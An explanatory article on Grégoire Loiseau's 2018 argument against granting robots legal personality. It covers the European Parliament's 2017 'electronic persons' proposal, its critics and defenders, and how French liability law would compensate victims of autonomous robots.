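# Grégoire Loiseau's 2018 case against legal personality for robots

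## What proposal was Loiseau answering?

"La personnalité juridique des robots : une monstruosité juridique" ("The legal personality of robots: a legal monstrosity") is a short article that the French law professor Grégoire Loiseau published in 2018 in *La Semaine Juridique*, a weekly for French lawyers. In it he opposed the European Parliament's suggestion, made the year before, that the most autonomous robots might one day become "electronic persons", liable in their own name for the damage they cause.

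Loiseau has taught at the Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne since 2003. *Grégoire Loiseau*, his profile page at CMS Francis Lefebvre, the law firm he joined in 2025, lists fields that include employment law, digital law, contract law and the law of persons, the branch of civil law that determines who counts as a person and what follows from that status. He had written about robots before. *Faut-il conférer la personnalité juridique aux (robots) androïdes ?* (Audit, 2024) cites a 2014 article that he and Matthieu Bourgeois published in the same weekly on contracts that people make through a robot.

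### Persons, things and estates

French law classifies everything as either a person or a thing. A person has legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. A thing has no rights or duties, so persons can own, use and sell it, and they answer for the harm it causes.

Human beings are natural persons. The law also treats companies, associations and public bodies as legal persons (*personnes morales*) so that they can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Every person, human or not, has an estate (*patrimoine*) made up of all their assets and debts, and creditors can claim payment from it.

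Suppose a bakery trades as a limited company and owns a delivery van, and an employee driving the van knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist can sue the company, even though it has no body and wasn't driving. If the court finds for the cyclist, the company pays from its own estate, which includes its insurance, its bank account and, if necessary, its ovens. The shareholders' savings belong to separate estates and are usually out of the cyclist's reach. A manager speaks for the company in court, since a legal person can act only through human beings. The van is one of the company's assets, so nobody sues it.

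If a robot that finds its own way through the streets replaced the van, existing law would still treat it as a thing, and some person would have to answer for it. The Parliament's idea would have made the robot a legal person, like the company, so that it could be held liable itself.

The size of that step depends on what one takes legal personality to be. Audit describes it first as a technique, which lawmakers have long applied to more than human beings. New Zealand, for example, gave it to the Whanganui river in 2017. But Audit adds that conferring it is never quite neutral, because doing so recognises that the recipient has interests of its own that deserve a defence. Advocates of robot personality relied on the first point, while opponents relied mostly on the second.

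### The resolution of February 2017

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015, and the group delivered a draft on 31 May 2016. These dates come from *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study that the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans wrote for the committee later that year. Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, was the member in charge of the file. The committee's final version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), is dated 27 January 2017, and the full Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February.

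The members were concerned about a possible gap in compensation. According to the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), existing rules work when a victim can trace the robot's act to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. A victim may also have a claim against the producer, but must prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them. A robot that learns from its own experience may do harm that nobody foresaw, and without any manufacturing defect. The members feared that the ordinary rules would then not identify anyone who had to pay. Loiseau disputed this premise.

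The Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world "independently of external control or influence", and added that this autonomy is purely technological. To count as a "smart robot", a machine had to acquire autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, have at least a minor physical support and not be biologically alive; the ability to learn was optional. The definition therefore excluded programs with no physical body, but it covered many machines far less advanced than the "most sophisticated autonomous robots" for which the Parliament considered legal personality.

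Electronic persons appear in paragraph 59, as the last of six possibilities that the Parliament asked the European Commission to "explore, analyse and consider":

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out, much as motorists insure their cars;
- (b) a compensation fund, whose purpose would go beyond paying victims when no insurance covers the damage;
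- (c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into such a fund or joins in taking out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee and periodic contributions;
- (e) an individual registration number in a Union register, so that anyone dealing with a robot could find out which fund stands behind it and within what limits;
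- (f) in the long run, "a specific legal status for robots", under which the most advanced autonomous machines, if no others, could count as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Options (a) to (e) do not require a new kind of legal person. Even under (c), which would directly favour manufacturers by capping liability, the robot remains a thing. Option (f) would make the robot a debtor, with no indication of where its money would come from.

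None of this was law, because under the EU treaties the Parliament can ask the Commission for a legislative proposal but cannot draft one itself. The law firm Dentons explained at the time that the Commission could decline if it gave reasons. The Parliament formally requested a directive on robotics, but in the annex on what that directive should contain, the passage on civil liability calls for compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund and does not mention electronic persons. Under paragraph 56, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot" for the time being.

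Fortune (2016) quoted the draft motion as contemplating electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", but the adopted paragraph kept only the obligation to repair damage. Fortune also reported that the German engineering association VDMA found the proposals too complicated and too early.

French readers, though, had a stronger text than English ones. Where the English has "a specific legal status", the French version from the European Parliament (2017) has "une personnalité juridique spécifique aux robots", a legal personality specific to robots. The Parliament's own French summary, *Règles de droit civil sur la robotique* (2017), repeats the phrase and reduces the six options to three: insurance, a fund and personality. The difference matters to a civil lawyer because "personnalité juridique" is a term of art, and whatever has it is a person, while a "status" can be many things.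 The French Civil Code, for example, gives animals a special status as living beings endowed with sensitivity, but still applies the rules on property to them. The translators did not invent the idea of personality, since the English paragraph also uses the terms "electronic persons" and "electronic personality". But the French version introduces the idea from the start as legal personality, the expression Loiseau used in his title.

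The French phrase may also have made the proposal look firmer than it was. In the review *Le robot-personne ou Frankenstein revisité*, which discusses Loiseau's article, Rouvière (2018) says the resolution "recommends" giving robots legal personality, but the Parliament had asked for a study of the consequences.

### Bensoussan's robot person

In France, Alain Bensoussan, a Paris barrister who specialises in technology law and founded an association for the law of robots, had already been arguing for a "robot personality" since 2013. In his first column on the subject, for the magazine *Planète Robots*, he granted that it made no sense to give robots human rights such as the right to life or the vote. He took companies and associations as his model instead. Their personality, he wrote, is a pure legal construction that answers practical needs and lets them own an estate, open a bank account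 and sue. After the resolution, in a column from his firm, Lexing (2017), he argued that the existence of legal persons proves there is no obstacle in principle to a personality for robots.

*Faudra-t-il donner une personnalité juridique aux robots?* (Cormon, 2015), an interview-based article, gives the fullest outline of the scheme. To become a legal person, a robot would have to be named on a register of robots, have an estate comprising the goods it needs to function, perhaps supplemented by bank guarantees, and carry insurance against the damage it might cause. Robots that posed greater risks would need larger estates. In return, the robot could hold property, open a bank account, bring legal proceedings and enjoy data protection. Bensoussan was willing to add a right to dignity and privacy.

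Bensoussan included that last item because robots that look after elderly people or work with autistic children gather information about their health and private lives, which he wanted the law to protect. In a March 2017 column, also on the site of Lexing, he defined "digital dignity" as a ban on using AI to violate *human* dignity. So some of the robot's rights would in practice protect the people around it. He did not explain why that protection has to be a right belonging to the machine, when data protection law could impose the same duties on whoever operates it.

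In *Droit des robots* (Bensoussan, 2015), an interview with the legal journal *Recueil Dalloz*, Bensoussan said that existing compensation rules could apparently handle most of the robots then in use. He presented robot personality as a concept for later, once the technology had advanced, and placed it in a new category between persons and things. He would base it on the robot's freedom. He argued that a machine that can set rules for itself, even within limits drawn by humans, keeps some freedom, and that this was enough to change the paradigm. This second argument is hard to reconcile with his comparison with companies, which have legal personality because it is useful, regardless of whether they are free.

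Bensoussan's scheme and the Parliament's paragraph differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. The Parliament listed registration and insurance as options in their own right, while Bensoussan made them conditions of personality. He also required an estate, which option (f) lacked, though somebody would still have to fund it. He attached rights to the status, although the Parliament had removed them. Bensoussan still welcomed the Parliament's initiative, and French critics of "robot personality" usually addressed both proposals at once.

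### The open letter of spring 2018

In early 2018 the Commission was preparing its first communication on artificial intelligence, due on 25 April. Nevejans, who had written the 2016 study for the committee, taught law at the Université d'Artois and sat on the ethics committee of the French national research centre CNRS. She feared that the communication would include legal personality for robots. In her call for signatures, Nevejans (2018), *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she explained that she had written an open letter to "fight against this drift". She had also argued in Nevejans (2017), *Comment protéger l'homme face aux robots ?*, that there was no legal vacuum to fill where human safety was concerned.

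The letter became public in April 2018. Reports give different numbers of signatories because the list stayed open. In mid-April, Delcker's Politico report *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (2018) put the number at 156 experts from 14 countries, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. By 8 June, 257 people had signed the letter, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by a Utrecht academic who had signed it.

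The signatories first objected on technical grounds, denying that liability for self-learning robots would be impossible to prove. They attributed this belief to science fiction, sensational press coverage and "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots" (quoted in Gizmodo). Euronews (2018) quoted them as calling the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

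In their legal objection, which UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* printed in full, they rejected each available model for a robot's legal status. They argued that a robot modelled on the natural person would acquire human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. A legal person needs human beings to represent and direct it, and a robot has none. The trust, an arrangement of English origin in which a trustee manages assets for someone else's benefit, is complicated, needs a human trustee and would leave the question of liability open.

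The argument about companies is the weakest of these. A robot has an owner or operator, and lawmakers could require it to have a human representative, as they require companies to have directors. Delvaux told Delcker that the whole point was for a robot to remain a machine with a human backing it. Ruling out three existing models also doesn't refute Bensoussan's claim to have a new one. The signatories had a stronger point when they asked what the new status was for if humans had to stand behind it anyway. Nevejans and the roboticist Noel Sharkey suspected that it would serve to shield manufacturers. Nevejans told Delcker, "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers".

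Delvaux replied in a press release on 13 April. According to Hansens's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that the experts had read only part of her report, that the Parliament had merely asked for a study, and that she preferred to place liability on whoever is best able to prevent the risk. The text of the resolution supports her account of the request for a study. Bensoussan answered the letter that summer in *Réflexions sur la personne robot*, published in Planète Robots, and denied that the status would make machines the equals of humans or relieve manufacturers of responsibility.

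Others had doubts that did not depend on taking either side. At a seminar in Utrecht on 28 May, the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries asked whether the Union had the power to create such a status, since its treaty basis is the internal market and the matter belongs to national civil law. The RENFORCE blogger left thinking that the Parliament should have drafted paragraph 59(f) far more cautiously, and signed the letter for that reason.

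Loiseau's article appeared the same year, as number 597 in the 2018 volume of *La Semaine Juridique*. Rouvière reviewed it in that year's third issue of the *Revue trimestrielle de droit civil*, the leading French journal of private law. Like the letter's signatories, Loiseau thought existing liability rules were enough. He also argued that the law would contradict itself by treating a robot as a person and a thing at once, an objection that Rouvière singles out and that the letter had not made.

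## Why did Loiseau call a robot with legal personality a monstrosity?

The fullest public account of Loiseau's article is a one-paragraph summary in Rouvière's review. According to Rouvière, Loiseau argued that a robot with legal personality would be a contradiction, both a person and a thing, even if its personality were only a technical device for settling claims and implied nothing about what a robot is. He thought existing liability law could already compensate victims, so compensating them didn't require a new kind of person. He concluded that the real aim was ideological, to raise robots to a form of humanity. He saw the same movement in the fundamental rights of companies and the promotion of animals as "sentient beings", and he linked it to transhumanism, which seeks to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. He expected this movement to end in a new hierarchy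 of "persons", ranked by their degree of technological perfection.

Loiseau had probably used the word "monstrosity" before 2018. Slama, in *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?*, quotes him as calling legal personality for robots "une monstruosité juridique" (a legal monstrosity) that would drag us into a "spirale schizophrénique" (a schizophrenic spiral). Slama's footnote first cites Loiseau's 2015 article in *Recueil Dalloz*, "Des robots et des hommes" ("Of robots and men"), then adds the 2018 article with a "see also". This suggests that both phrases date from 2015, but Slama may have taken the first from the title of the 2018 article, where it also appears.

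Rouvière thought of Frankenstein, but "monster" is also an old term in the law of persons. The seventeenth-century jurist Jean Domat used it for births without human form, which he did not count as persons. That sense fits Loiseau's complaint well, though he may not have had it in mind.

### A person and a thing at once

Suppose a delivery robot that is legally an electronic person knocks down a cyclist. She can sue the robot, and she can also sue its manufacturer for putting a defective product on the market. In the same lawsuit, the robot is both a defendant and a product that its owner can sell before the hearing.

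Loiseau thought legal personality for robots would upset the basic structure of French law. In a 2015 essay on the law of persons for the Revue de droit d'Assas, he described the whole legal system as resting on the relation between person and thing, subject and object, being and having. He allowed that inventive minds might escape this binary structure, and named the supporters of animal rights and robot rights as examples. But he wanted reason to be uncompromising ("intransigeante") here, even at the risk of seeming academic. He called the person the law's compass ("la boussole du droit est la personne") and thought it unreasonable to upset that compass by counting animals or robots among legal actors. He wrote that legal actors merely protect animals, and he called robots "supplétifs mécaniques", mechanical auxiliaries.

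A robot with legal personality is a contradiction only if persons and things are mutually exclusive categories, and that is a choice of legal classification. For centuries, Roman law did not treat them that way. Masters owned and sold their slaves, yet Roman jurists dealt with slaves under the law of persons, and a slave could run a business with a *peculium*, a fund that the master left in his hands. Some scholars now propose a digital *peculium* for AI agents. Roman slavery is not a model to follow, but it shows that a legal system can function with beings who are both owned and treated as actors. Loiseau's objection therefore rests less on logic than on a view of what the law ought to keep apart.

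Lawmakers could also avoid the overlap. Shipowners often put each ship in its own company, so that the ship remains a thing while the company is a person, and nobody finds this contradictory. A legislature could do the same for each robot, and Bensoussan's scheme, with its register and separate estate, comes close to that. But the legal person would then be a registered entity that owned the machine, rather than the machine itself, and such an entity can already be created by forming a company.

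Others would drop the division between persons and things. In an essay in *Métamorphoses du (sujet de) droit* (Djordjevic and Raptopoulos, 2026), Diana Mocanu and Pierre Walckiers treat legal status as a bundle of separate legal positions that lawmakers can add or remove one at a time. A robot might then be liable for damage without being able to own a house or claim privacy. On this view, the question of whether a robot is a person or a thing is badly framed, and the contradiction Loiseau sees does not arise.

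Loiseau's own 2015 essay leaves some room for giving robots a purely technical personality. He divided the civil law of persons into two bodies of rules. One organises a person's social existence, including the capacity to hold and exercise rights. The other protects the person's humanity and is rooted in dignity. A purely technical personality would place robots under the first body of rules but not the second. To rule that out, Loiseau had to show that applying the first tends to lead to applying the second, which is why his precedents matter so much.

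### The comparison with companies

The obvious reply to Loiseau is that the law already recognizes many persons who aren't human. Bensoussan inferred from the legal personality of companies and associations that nothing in principle prevents robots from having it too. Delvaux made the same comparison in a March 2017 interview with the journal *Expertises*, which Audit quotes. She said that the robot would not become a person, and that its status would resemble the personality of legal persons. Audit points out that this is contradictory on its face, since a legal person is a person in law, but he takes her to have meant only that robots would not be treated like human beings.

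How well the comparison with companies holds depends on what a company is, and lawyers have disagreed about that since the nineteenth century. According to the fiction theory, which they usually trace to the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, only human beings are persons by nature, and the state pretends that companies are persons too because this is useful. Defenders of the reality theory, including Léon Michoud and Raymond Saleilles in France, answered that a group with its own interests, and with organs to express them, already exists before the law recognises it.

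In 1954 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, sided with the reality theory in a case about the works committee of a steel plant at Saint-Chamond. The legislation of the time gave legal personality to company-wide committees but did not address committees for a single plant. The court held that the plant committee was still a legal person. It reasoned that personality is not created by statute but belongs in principle to every group that can express itself collectively in defence of lawful interests worthy of legal protection. The legislature may, however, take personality away from a category of groups.

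A robot fails this test. A single machine is not a group, and although it may produce sentences, it would have to express interests of its own. Interests usually come from consciousness and sensitivity, and Bensoussan himself wrote in his 2017 Lexing column, *Le droit des robots de l'I.A. et la robohumanité*, that robots have neither. French judges could therefore not create robot personality by extending the Saint-Chamond ruling, and the legislature would have to do it.

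Under the fiction theory, legal personality is a useful pretence, and the legislature is free to grant it to robots. Bensoussan is therefore right that there is no obstacle of principle. But the legislature could equally grant it to a lift or a lawnmower, so the existence of companies gives no reason to choose robots. Bensoussan also mixed the fiction theory with the reality theory. He called the personality of companies a pure legal construction, which fits the fiction theory. Yet in *Les robots ont-ils une personnalité ?*, his first column on the subject, he found their status especially interesting because it amounts to more than the sum of the people who act within the company, as a defender of the reality theory would also say.

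Rouvière answers the comparison differently, arguing that a company can speak only through a representative, so there is always a human being behind the mask of its fictitious personality. He doesn't attribute this argument to Loiseau. If it is only about the need for a representative, it is as weak here as in the open letter, since a robot could have one too. It is stronger as an argument about decisions, because a company's personality gives legal form to decisions made by people, while a robot's would give legal form to decisions made by a machine. Directors decide to close a company's factory, but no human being decides that an autonomous robot will swerve into a cyclist. A representative would only come in afterwards to answer for it.

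French law requires a group of humans less strictly than the Saint-Chamond formula suggests. Audit notes that companies with a single shareholder have become common. A foundation has no members and consists of assets that someone has dedicated to a purpose. It is a closer model for a robot with a compensation fund than the trading company that Bensoussan and Delvaux had in mind, but humans still found it, administer it and choose its purpose.

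### Idols and rivers

Gods, rivers and nature are harder cases than companies for someone who ties legal personality to human beings, and Rouvière lists several examples. Indian law has allowed a Hindu idol to sue for the return of property. In 1991 the Court of Appeal in London accepted proceedings in the name of the god Shiva against a company that had acquired a statuette of him. A Bolivian law of 2010 gave legal personality to nature. In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand held that a river could have fundamental rights as a living person. Audit adds the gods of antiquity, whom the law then recognised as holders of rights, and the medieval trials of animals. New Zealand went furthest in its wording, with a 2017 act, quoted by Audit, that gives the Whanganui river "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person".

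These examples show that legal persons need not be human beings or their associations. Rouvière doesn't report Loiseau as denying this. Loiseau's argument concerned the categories of French law today, and none of the modern examples is French. In all the modern examples, human beings act for the legal person. Worshippers or temple managers act for an idol, and the New Zealand act provides for two people to speak for the river, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in it. As with companies, this reliance on human beings doesn't by itself exclude a robot.

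Audit argues that lawmakers made idols and rivers into persons more to honour what particular peoples believe about the world than for convenience. This helps Loiseau, because the best counterexamples to the contradiction he alleges also support his next step, the suspicion that granting personality to a non-human being expresses a view of what that being is.

The Indian rivers are also an example of what can happen when legal personality brings liability. The Uttarakhand court had made a similar order for the Ganges and the Yamuna earlier that month. The state government appealed, asking among other things who would have to compensate flood victims, and the Supreme Court of India suspended the order in July 2017.

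### From "unnecessary" to "ideological"

Even if existing liability rules are enough, those who want robots to be persons may have misjudged the law rather than acted out of ideology. The members of the European Parliament feared that some victims would go uncompensated, and if they were wrong, they made a technical mistake.

Some writers want robots to be persons for a technical purpose other than compensation, so that they can conclude contracts as agents for their owners. Audit thinks this unnecessary too, because nobody has felt the need to give vending machines legal personality so that they can sell drinks. Audit sorts the case for robot personality into three arguments: that it is a useful technique, that robots are acquiring a freedom to decide, and that it serves human interests. The contract argument belongs to the first kind, even if it is weak. Loiseau's description of a robot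 with legal personality as a monstrosity best fits the argument from freedom.

Loiseau himself seems to have had a second explanation. Audit cites the 2018 article to support the view that making robots liable goes together with relieving the people who would otherwise have to pay. That motive is commercial and doesn't require any belief about the humanity of machines. Someone could have both motives, but because the commercial one is also a possible explanation, Loiseau can't infer the ideological one merely from the lack of a technical need.

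Loiseau needed direct evidence, and the Parliament supplied little. It had dropped the reference to robots' rights, described their autonomy as purely technological and kept responsibility with humans for the time being. Bensoussan supplied much more. In a 2015 interview on Lexing's site, he conceded that existing rules could apparently deal with most robots, but he still wanted to single out the intelligent robot's place among legal categories. He went further in a column for Lexing in the summer of 2018, where one heading presents legal personality as a "natural right of robots". Natural law, in the tradition he was drawing on, consists of principles that hold whether or not a state has enacted them. His precedent was the growth, after the Second World War, of international law founded on universal values. If robots have personality by natural right, they have it whether or not it is useful.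 Slama, who is open to rights for future androids, put a question mark in brackets after the words "droit naturel".

Bensoussan denied that he wanted to make machines human. In a 2017 column he wrote that robots are neither "objects plus" nor "humans minus", and that their personality was not meant to make them the equals or symbolic rivals of human beings. In July 2018 he told readers of Lexing that the status would help to bring AI safely into everyday life. These denials sound sincere, though in the 2017 column he also looked forward to a "robohumanity". Loiseau's charge of ideology holds up reasonably well against Bensoussan's argument from natural law, but it is mostly conjecture when applied to the Parliament.

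Loiseau's own view that the person must be the law's compass is also a value judgement. It may be a good one, but he could not dismiss the other side merely for having values too.

People may also gradually come to treat robots as human without anyone planning it. Slama recounts a workshop in which Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, asked participants to mistreat Pleo, a small robot dinosaur, and they felt uneasy or refused. He also describes an American military test of a six-legged mine-clearing robot, which ended early because the soldiers found it hard to watch the machine lose its limbs. Slama concludes that such attachment might justify some special status, but not fundamental rights. Audit is more worried. He expects that the personality of humanoid robots would inevitably take on elements of human personality over time, and that public opinion might force even reluctant lawyers to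 accept this.

### What companies gained, and animals did not

Loiseau uses precedents to answer those who promise that a robot's legal personality would be purely technical. Companies were given legal personality for practical reasons but later acquired fundamental rights too. In 2002, for example, French road-building companies brought a case before the European Court of Human Rights after inspectors searched their offices, and the court held that the right to respect for one's home can cover business premises. Loiseau had published an article on human rights for non-human persons in *Recueil Dalloz* in 2011, long before the Parliament's resolution.

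In the Revue de droit d'Assas, Loiseau described how rights multiply, though he was discussing human beings. He argued that once judges call a right fundamental, claimants use it to derive new ones. One of his examples was assisted dying. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights refused to derive a right to die from the right to life. Ten years later it accepted that a person's choice of how and when to die, if made freely, falls under the right to respect for private life.

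For robots to gain rights this way, somebody would have to claim them, and owners and manufacturers would have reason to. After an accident, for example, a victim's lawyer might ask for the data in a robot's memory, and the manufacturer might object in the name of the robot's privacy. Loiseau warned of this development, but Bensoussan saw it as part of the appeal. He was willing to include privacy among the robot's rights from the start. In his first column, he also said that one attraction of company status was that a company can obtain damages for harm to its image or reputation.

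Courts can stop rights from spreading to legal persons, however. In March 2016 the Cour de cassation ruled on a bakery company's objection to a neighbour's surveillance camera. It accepted that legal persons have a right to protection of their name, premises, correspondence and reputation, but held that only natural persons can rely on the Civil Code's right to privacy. Companies have thus long been legal persons without acquiring all the rights of natural persons. The precedent still suggests that rights could spread, since companies have acquired some of them.

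Animals are an even weaker precedent for giving robots legal personality. The Civil Code's recognition of animals' sensitivity in February 2015 was symbolic, and Loiseau could fairly see it as a step away from treating them as mere things, but the legislature did not make them persons. Someone who wanted to protect robots from cruelty, or keep people from becoming habitually cruel, could cite the same article of the Code as proof that a special status need not lead to personality.

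### A ranking of persons

The link to transhumanism is the least supported part of the argument as Rouvière reports it. He says Loiseau claims that the project amounts to creating a new human species, but he gives no evidence for this claim. The Parliament did discuss repairing and enhancing the human body in its 2017 resolution, but it did not connect this with electronic persons.

The proposed criterion for personality gives another reason to fear a ranking. The Parliament wanted the Commission to consider the new status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, and possibly for any robot that takes decisions autonomously or interacts independently with other people. Either way, technical performance would decide which machines became persons, a test that French law has never applied to human beings. A newborn baby and a patient in a coma are persons just as fully as a chess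 champion. Desmoulin-Canselier (2012), in *Les intelligences non humaines et le droit*, found human intelligence everywhere in the law under other names, such as will, consciousness and mental faculties. These matter when a judge decides whether a contract is valid or whether somebody needs a guardian, but they do not determine who is a person.

Still, a condition for becoming one kind of legal person need not extend to the others. A French company becomes a legal person only when it is on the commercial register, and nobody has concluded from this that human beings should have to register to become legal persons.

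## Who should pay when an autonomous robot causes harm?

According to Rouvière, the existing rules that Loiseau considered sufficient were defective-product liability, under which the victim sues the producer, and liability for things, under which the victim sues whoever has custody of the object.

### Suing the producer

Defective-product liability comes from a 1985 European directive, which France transposed in 1998. Under article 1245 of the Civil Code, a producer is liable for the damage that a defect in its product causes, whether or not it had a contract with the victim. "Producer" includes the makers of the finished product and its components, the importer into the European Union, and a company that puts its own brand on the product. If the victim can't identify the producer, the business that sold or supplied the product is liable instead.

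The victim has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people may legitimately expect, given its reasonably expected use and when it went into circulation. The accident alone does not prove a defect. Audit gives the example of a robot that crushes every hand it shakes, which a court would have little difficulty finding defective.

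The producer has several defences. It can show that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation, or that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to detect it. A court can also reduce the damages if the victim was at fault, but it cannot reduce them because a third party contributed to the accident.

For a long time it was unclear whether software by itself counted as a product. The European Commission said in 1988 that it did, but in 1999 it described products as tangible goods. The uncertainty mattered less for robots, because the manufacturer of the whole machine is liable even when the fault lies in the program. If a separate company wrote the program, it was harder to hold that company liable.

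### Suing the custodian

Liability for things is more generous to victims. French judges developed it from a few words in what is now article 1242 of the Civil Code, and Audit notes the irony that they did so to deal with accidents involving machines. The victim must show that the thing played an active part in the damage, which courts presume when a moving object hits someone. The custodian can be liable without being at fault, even if the thing has no defect. The main defences are force majeure (an outside event that the custodian could not foresee or prevent) and the victim's own fault.

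Most disputes are therefore about who had custody. The leading case, Franck, arose when a thief took a doctor's car and ran over a postman. In 1941 the Cour de cassation held that the doctor was no longer the custodian, because he had lost the use, direction and control of the car. Courts still presume that the owner is the custodian unless the owner proves that these powers had passed to someone else. Audit firmly concludes from this that the victim of an autonomous robot can always begin by suing its owner.

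### Is an off switch enough for control?

The word "control" is hard to apply to a machine that makes its own decisions. Loiseau accepted that a robot carrying out a task might make decisions its user had no command over. In a sentence Audit quotes from the 2018 article, he replied that this did not rule out control, if need be in the broad sense of "la capacité d'arrêter le fonctionnement de la machine", the ability to stop the machine from operating. Someone who can switch the robot off would thus meet the Franck test, even without choosing its movements.

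Audit disagrees. He argues that judges have traditionally justified custody by the custodian's power to prevent the damage, which a robot's user may not have. An elderly man who tells his robot to fetch a bottle from the kitchen controls where it goes but not how it gets there, which depends on the algorithm. In a harder case, the robot detects signs of dehydration on his skin, finds the bottle by his bed empty and sets off without being told to. Audit also cites the jurist Cédric Coulon, who finds it incoherent to base custody on control when people buy intelligent robots precisely so that they don't have to control them. One could add that an off switch only helps if someone is watching and reacts in time.

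But French courts have never required much control. In 1984 the Cour de cassation held that a three-year-old boy had custody of the stick he was holding when he fell from a swing and injured a playmate's eye. It did not matter whether he could understand the danger. Loiseau's broad definition looks less strained in light of that case, although the boy did have the stick in his hand. Audit himself thinks judges could treat an order to a robot as proof of custody without attracting much criticism. If they decided that the user had no control, custody would stay with the owner, and the victim could sue the owner instead.

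Loiseau took another approach in a 2014 article with Matthieu Bourgeois. According to Audit, they suggested reviving the jurist Berthold Goldman's 1947 distinction between custody of a thing's structure and custody of its behaviour. The Cour de cassation had adopted this distinction in 1956 in a case about bottles of liquid oxygen. Whoever handles a bottle badly is liable for the handling, while the manufacturer is liable for what is inside. Under the same rule for robots, the designer would pay for harm caused by the software, and the user would pay for harm caused by the user's instructions.

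Audit raises several objections to this:

- A robot's structure produces its behaviour. If it injures someone on the way from one room to another, the program steered it, but it was only there because the user had sent it. Both descriptions are true, and the distinction gives no way to choose between them.
- Goldman wanted to trace damage back to some human failing. Where a flaw was unavoidable given the technology of the day, he thought that nobody should be liable as custodian, which would leave the victim of an unpredictable robot with nothing.
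- French lawyers have generally refused to apply liability for things to intangible objects, and software is intangible.
- The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2002 that a country may not keep a general system of product liability that differs from the directive. A claim against a designer as custodian of the structure would often be a claim about a defective product under another name.

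The ability to stop the machine is a simpler test, because a court does not have to work out whether an instruction or the program caused the accident. It also places more of the liability on users. In 2014 their liability depended on what they had told the robot to do, whereas under the 2018 sentence they can still be in control when the robot makes decisions they never asked for. Loiseau may still have accepted the earlier distinction for claims against designers.

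### Behaviour learned after the sale

Claims against the producer are more difficult when a robot can learn. If a robot leaves the factory in good order and later learns a dangerous shortcut, the producer will say that the defect did not exist when the robot went into circulation. Audit finds that this defence seems unanswerable unless the capacity to learn dangerous behaviour is itself a defect.

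Loiseau doubts that a learning robot's unpredictability is a defect. Any machine that works out its own rules is somewhat unpredictable, so calling this a defect would amount to condemning all such machines. He also argues that people cannot legitimately expect a robot with advanced learning abilities to be as safe as one without them. But he makes an exception for harm that the designers could have foreseen and blocked. Even if they don't know what a robot will learn, they can block any action that would directly injure a person. He also rejects the idea that producers could use the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence, since everyone already knows that a learning program may learn something harmful.

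Under Audit's analysis, the producer therefore owes nothing for some accidents. In most of these, the owner would still be liable as custodian. Audit warns that if courts read the 2002 ruling strictly, they might decide that a victim who can't prove a defect has no other claim about the product's safety, in which case only new legislation could help. Courts seem unlikely to decide this when the defendant merely owns the robot. In 2011 the Court of Justice allowed France to hold a hospital liable without fault after a defective heated mattress burned a patient, because the hospital had used the mattress and not produced it.

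In 2015, Bensoussan conceded that existing law could apparently deal with most robots. The rules he had in mind included both of Loiseau's regimes and contractual duties of safety. He had doubts about cases such as a road accident in a car that was driving itself, where it might be hard to identify who owed compensation. Yet he proposed that people or companies should pay, starting with the supplier of the artificial intelligence, then the user, then the owner. The manufacturer would remain liable for safety defects. Given that list, it is hard to see what making the robot itself liable would add.

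Audit would make the owner automatically liable for harm caused by a robot's unforeseeable learned behaviour. The owner could not pass custody to a user and would have to take out insurance. An owner is easier to identify than whoever was benefiting from the robot at the moment of the accident. Producers would remain liable for defects and could be required to contribute to a guarantee fund. Audit's proposal goes further than Loiseau, who claims that the existing regimes suffice, but it still treats the robot as a thing.

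### An invented accident

The following case and its figures are invented. An elderly woman sends her care robot to the kitchen for water. On the way it knocks over a visitor, whose treatment, lost earnings and other losses come to 200,000 euros. The owner and the producer can each pay that sum, either themselves or through insurance. If the robot were an electronic person, its estate would contain 50,000 euros. The table covers each claim separately, and the entry for the electronic person applies if the visitor can't sue anyone else.

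| Claim | The visitor receives | The visitor bears |
|---|---|---|
| Against the owner, as custodian | €200,000 | €0 |
| Against the producer, with a defect proved | €200,000 | €0 |
| Against the producer, with no defect proved | €0 | €200,000 |
| Against the electronic person, uninsured | €50,000 | €150,000 |
| Against the electronic person, with an additional €100,000 of insurance | €150,000 | €50,000 |
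| Against the electronic person, with full insurance | €200,000 | €0 |

Under existing law, the visitor can sue both the owner and the producer, though he can't collect the same loss twice. If he can't prove a defect, he can still claim against the owner. If the uninsured electronic person is the only debtor, the visitor bears 150,000 euros of loss that the owner would otherwise have owed him. The robot may have even less money if it has already compensated an earlier victim.

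Lawmakers could prevent this by letting the visitor claim the remaining 150,000 euros from the owner or the producer. Audit thinks that would defeat the purpose. The argument for making the robot liable was that its autonomy made it wrong, or impossible, to hold the owner or producer responsible. Whoever put the 50,000 euros into the robot's estate would also expect protection in return, as a company's shareholders do.

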